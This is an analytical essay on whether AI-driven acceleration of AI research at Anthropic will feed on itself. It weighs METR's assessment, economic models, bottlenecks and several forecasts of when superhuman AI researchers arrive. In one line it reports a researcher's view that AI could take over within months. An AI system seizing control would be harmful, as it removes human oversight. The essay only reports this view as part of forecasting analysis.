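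## Will the speedup feed on itself?

AI will probably speed up AI research more in 2027 than it does now, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the speedup can keep growing by itself. Forecasts based on METR's assessment of Anthropic range from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the arrival of superhuman AI researchers. A forecast can go from dramatic to fairly modest with small changes in what forecasters assume about the past six months.

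### What the loop needs

A better model makes researchers more productive, so they find better algorithms sooner. The next model then arrives earlier and makes them more productive again. But each round uses up some of the easier ideas, which makes the next gain harder. The loop accelerates only if each gain in capability speeds up research more than the added difficulty slows it down.

The table shows how many months each step forward takes at a hypothetical company that never adds staff or chips, depending on how much each new model adds to the company's research effort. The first step takes 12 months, and each later step needs 50% more research effort than the one before.

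| Research effort added by each new model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 29 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 100% | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |

In the bottom row, the steps shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into four years, which no real company could achieve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

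A company's pace of progress can nearly double without meeting that condition. If the company in the top row started hiring people and buying chips fast enough to add 50% to its research effort every year, each step would take a steady 12 months without AI. With AI adding 20% per step, progress would speed up over many years until it was about 1.8 times as fast, then level off. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in one year, so either its feedback loop is stronger than this or it got a large one-time gain when its staff adopted agents.

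Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the loop is. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms had both been roughly tripling every year, which suggests that effort has to grow in proportion to efficiency. Gaining one point on the public ECI takes about 15% more efficiency, so each one-point gain has to increase research effort by at least 15%, or the next point will take longer.

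They then compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. The newer model scored 16 points higher. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, as Anthropic's April survey suggested, each point raised productivity by about 9%. At 15% per point, staff would now be more than nine times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and labour is only part of research effort, so the true return may be well below 9%. But the threshold is also uncertain. They list another estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient every year instead of three times, which lowers the threshold to about 7%. A 9% return would then be enough to sustain the loop.

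Anthropic's later polls don't clearly show that the return per point has risen. Staff estimates rose from fourfold in April to 12-fold in October, while the company's best model gained about 14 points on METR's trend line. The estimates therefore rose by about 8% per point. These were informal guesses by different groups of people, so the comparison can't rule out a stronger feedback loop either.

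The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the shortfall is much larger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses the same economic model to estimate that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his threshold is also 15%, his estimate implies that each point adds only 1.5% to 3%, and that AI has made researchers about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since February 2025. That range is close to Redwood Research's guess in April but hard to reconcile with what METR found in October. Naam wrote in September, when no acceleration was visible yet, and he gave that as one of his reasons.

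### Two guesses about last May

The AI Futures Project infers from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Nobody measured the speedup in May, but a defensible starting point is either the factor of about 1.2 implied by Redwood Research's guess about researcher uplift or the factor of about 1.4 implied by Kwa's central estimate.

If the speedup rose from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, the excess over 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7 and doubled about every 3.3 months. If it rose from 1.4, the excess grew from 0.4 to 0.7 and doubled about every 7.4 months. With a doubling time of d months, the speedup t months after November 2026 is

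1 + 0.7 × 2^(t/d).

| Speedup in May 2026 | Excess doubles every | May 2027 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.3 months | 3.5 | 9.6 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 4.9 months | 2.6 | 4.8 | 22 |
| 1.4 | 7.4 months | 2.2 | 3.1 | 7.6 |

By November 2027, Anthropic would have made about four years of progress at the old pace in the top row and a little over two in the bottom row. A disagreement of 0.2 about the past leads to a threefold disagreement about the speedup a year from now and a fourteenfold one the year after.

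The November figure is also uncertain. METR's plausible range for Anthropic's pace, combined with its guess that AI caused 80% of the increase, allows an AI speedup as low as 1.24. If the speedup was 1.2 in May and 1.24 in November, the same method gives 1.35 for November 2027. The shape of the curve is also a guess, because many curves pass through the same two points. A straight line through 1.2 and 1.7 reaches 2.7 in November 2027 rather than 9.6.

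### Superintelligence within a year?

The day after METR published, Ajeya Cotra estimated that for AI to have doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must be making researchers about ten times as productive. She compares this to a time warp in which researchers experience ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired.

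The next models should then speed these researchers up further. She estimates that a year's work now takes about a month, and would soon take even less. If this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027.

Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and makes it conditional on the acceleration compounding. She also calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain and says a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible. Her argument that ideas get harder to find also counts against a simple extrapolation, because uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. METR's data show that Anthropic sped up, but they cover too short a period to show that the speedup compounds.

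Four days later, the AI Futures Project published forecasts by several methods. They mostly concern a Superhuman AI Researcher, which Lifland and colleagues define as an AI good enough that a company with it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|---|
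| Research judgment | AI's judgment keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for AI's share of its research continue their trend | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each point adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Better software alone can sustain the acceleration | Sometime in 2027 |
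| The group's own model | AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The method based on research judgment doesn't need a feedback loop to reach the milestone in 2027. The recent pace is already high enough that extending it in a straight line, with no further speedup from automation, gives that date. Whether the method allows for uncertainty in its parameters changes the date by only two months.

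The labour-uplift method gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues suspect that uplift will grow faster than exponentially, which would bring the date forward, but also that staff exaggerate it, which would push the date back. The automation-level method starts from the chart showing that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated the same data and projected that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads.

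In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if better software can sustain the acceleration without more chips. Whether it can is the point in dispute, so the model is useful for estimating how fast a strong feedback loop would run, but not for judging whether the loop is strong.

The group's own model gives the earliest date because of how the forecasters used it. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In the median one, AI's research judgment matched that of a median human researcher by September, after which automation speeds up progress further. But such futures had been very rare in the August forecasts, even with the most aggressive settings. The February date therefore depends on a few unusual combinations of assumptions, which nobody had reason to check closely before. When the group also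 required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because in most of the simulations they had kept, the speedup had grown even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November.

The similar dates support one another less than they seem to, because several of the methods rely on the same year of data from one company. All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. By November, the group thought the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, but the group's outlook changed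 a great deal in nine months.

Other forecasters changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants companies to pause.

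### Chips, training runs and data

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz adds that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell which ones METR examined or how close any of them was to limiting progress. The finding also doesn't rule out constraints that would slow an acceleration without stopping it.

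Andrew O'Shei, a software developer who replied directly to METR and Cotra, expects the constraint to be physical. Engineers with agents can write and debug an experiment in hours, but O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that testing the idea still takes "cluster time, power, and clean data". Faster researchers would then spend more of their time waiting for hardware.

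In the version of Greenblatt's formula with a ceiling, no amount of labour could make overall progress more than about 1.8 times as fast on the same chips, and even 1.7 times would take an uplift of about 15. If that ceiling were real, Anthropic would be close to it, and the acceleration would soon end. If AI makes progress twice as fast next year on the same chips, the ceiling must be higher, or there is none.

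History offers little guidance on which is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to use data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

The supply of chips can also grow. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these produce better models. This economic loop could sustain an acceleration that better algorithms alone could not. It is slower because data centres take time to build, and local opposition can stop them. Such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

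Training runs also limit the speedup. For the company that spends four months on research and two on training, even instant research could at most triple the pace unless training became shorter too. Some better algorithms help only in larger runs. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms eventually stop improving capabilities unless training computation also grows. They note, as a possible reason for optimism about the loop, that companies may have found algorithms suited to large runs mainly because they kept making their runs larger. A company with fixed computation might look for different algorithms.

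Data could slow this feedback loop or become part of it. AI companies buy thousands of simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning, with tasks and scoring rules that human experts design. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), by the pseudonymous invertedpassion, argues that agents can now speed up every part of this process, including interviewing the experts. The author concludes that a crude form of the loop is already running, but expects it to produce AI that is superhuman at some things and poor at others.

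### Low-hanging fruit and weak judgment

Agents may be making the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that reaches only the low branches picks quickly at first, but people then have to pick the rest. If agents are similarly limited, their early gains would be a poor guide to how much they can improve an algorithm overall.

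The same problem arises when AI can improve only some parts of training. Suppose a model needs two kinds of computation that cost $50 million each, and AI makes the first kind ten times as efficient. The total falls from $100 million to $55 million, so the company gets 1.8 times as much for its money. Another tenfold improvement in the first kind lowers the total only to $50.5 million, a gain of 9%. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. Some of the checkable work also has a limit, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

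Research judgment was AI models' clearest weakness in early 2026. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reports that models often failed completely at producing interesting hypotheses and research plans. It describes a hypothetical laboratory where 800 of the 1,000 technical staff look for efficiency gains within the current approach. The essay considers it unlikely that ten times as many researchers would find those gains ten times as fast, because people may already be finding most of the practical ones. It suggests that automated researchers might double the rate, or raise it by only 20%.

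Models have improved since then, though in November METR's tests still showed they were weak at designing evaluations. A researcher with good ideas may also not need a model to supply them. If agents can test a hundred variations of her hypothesis, she can be wrong more often and still make progress. That helps only if she has enough chips to run the tests, so weak judgment increases the need for chips and is harder to make up for when they are scarce.

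### A one-time gain from adopting agents

Some of the recent speedup may come from companies using far more AI rather than from better AI. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't grow 100-fold again unless it is still below 1%. Anthropic's staff likewise went, in about a year, from doing nearly all their own coding to doing little of it, and they can make that change only once.

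Adoption and better models are hard to separate, because people use agents more when the agents improve. But they lead to different forecasts. If adoption caused most of the gain, the speedup should level off during 2027 even while the models continue to improve. If better models caused most of it, each new model should add to the speedup, even among researchers who already give agents all the work they can.

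Two critics question the evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes METR as close to the industry it monitors and points out that the redacted report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. invertedpassion also raises the timing and notes that the sale gave Anthropic an interest in appearing to accelerate. METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided what outsiders could see. That is a good reason to want the bottleneck analysis released, but a weaker reason to think it is wrong.

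Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, the economists behind the September model, also find the case for a fizzle unconvincing. In a note published by METR (2026) on an earlier version of their paper, they considered possible shortages of data, chips and training computation, and the chance that AI's skills would prove too narrow. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".
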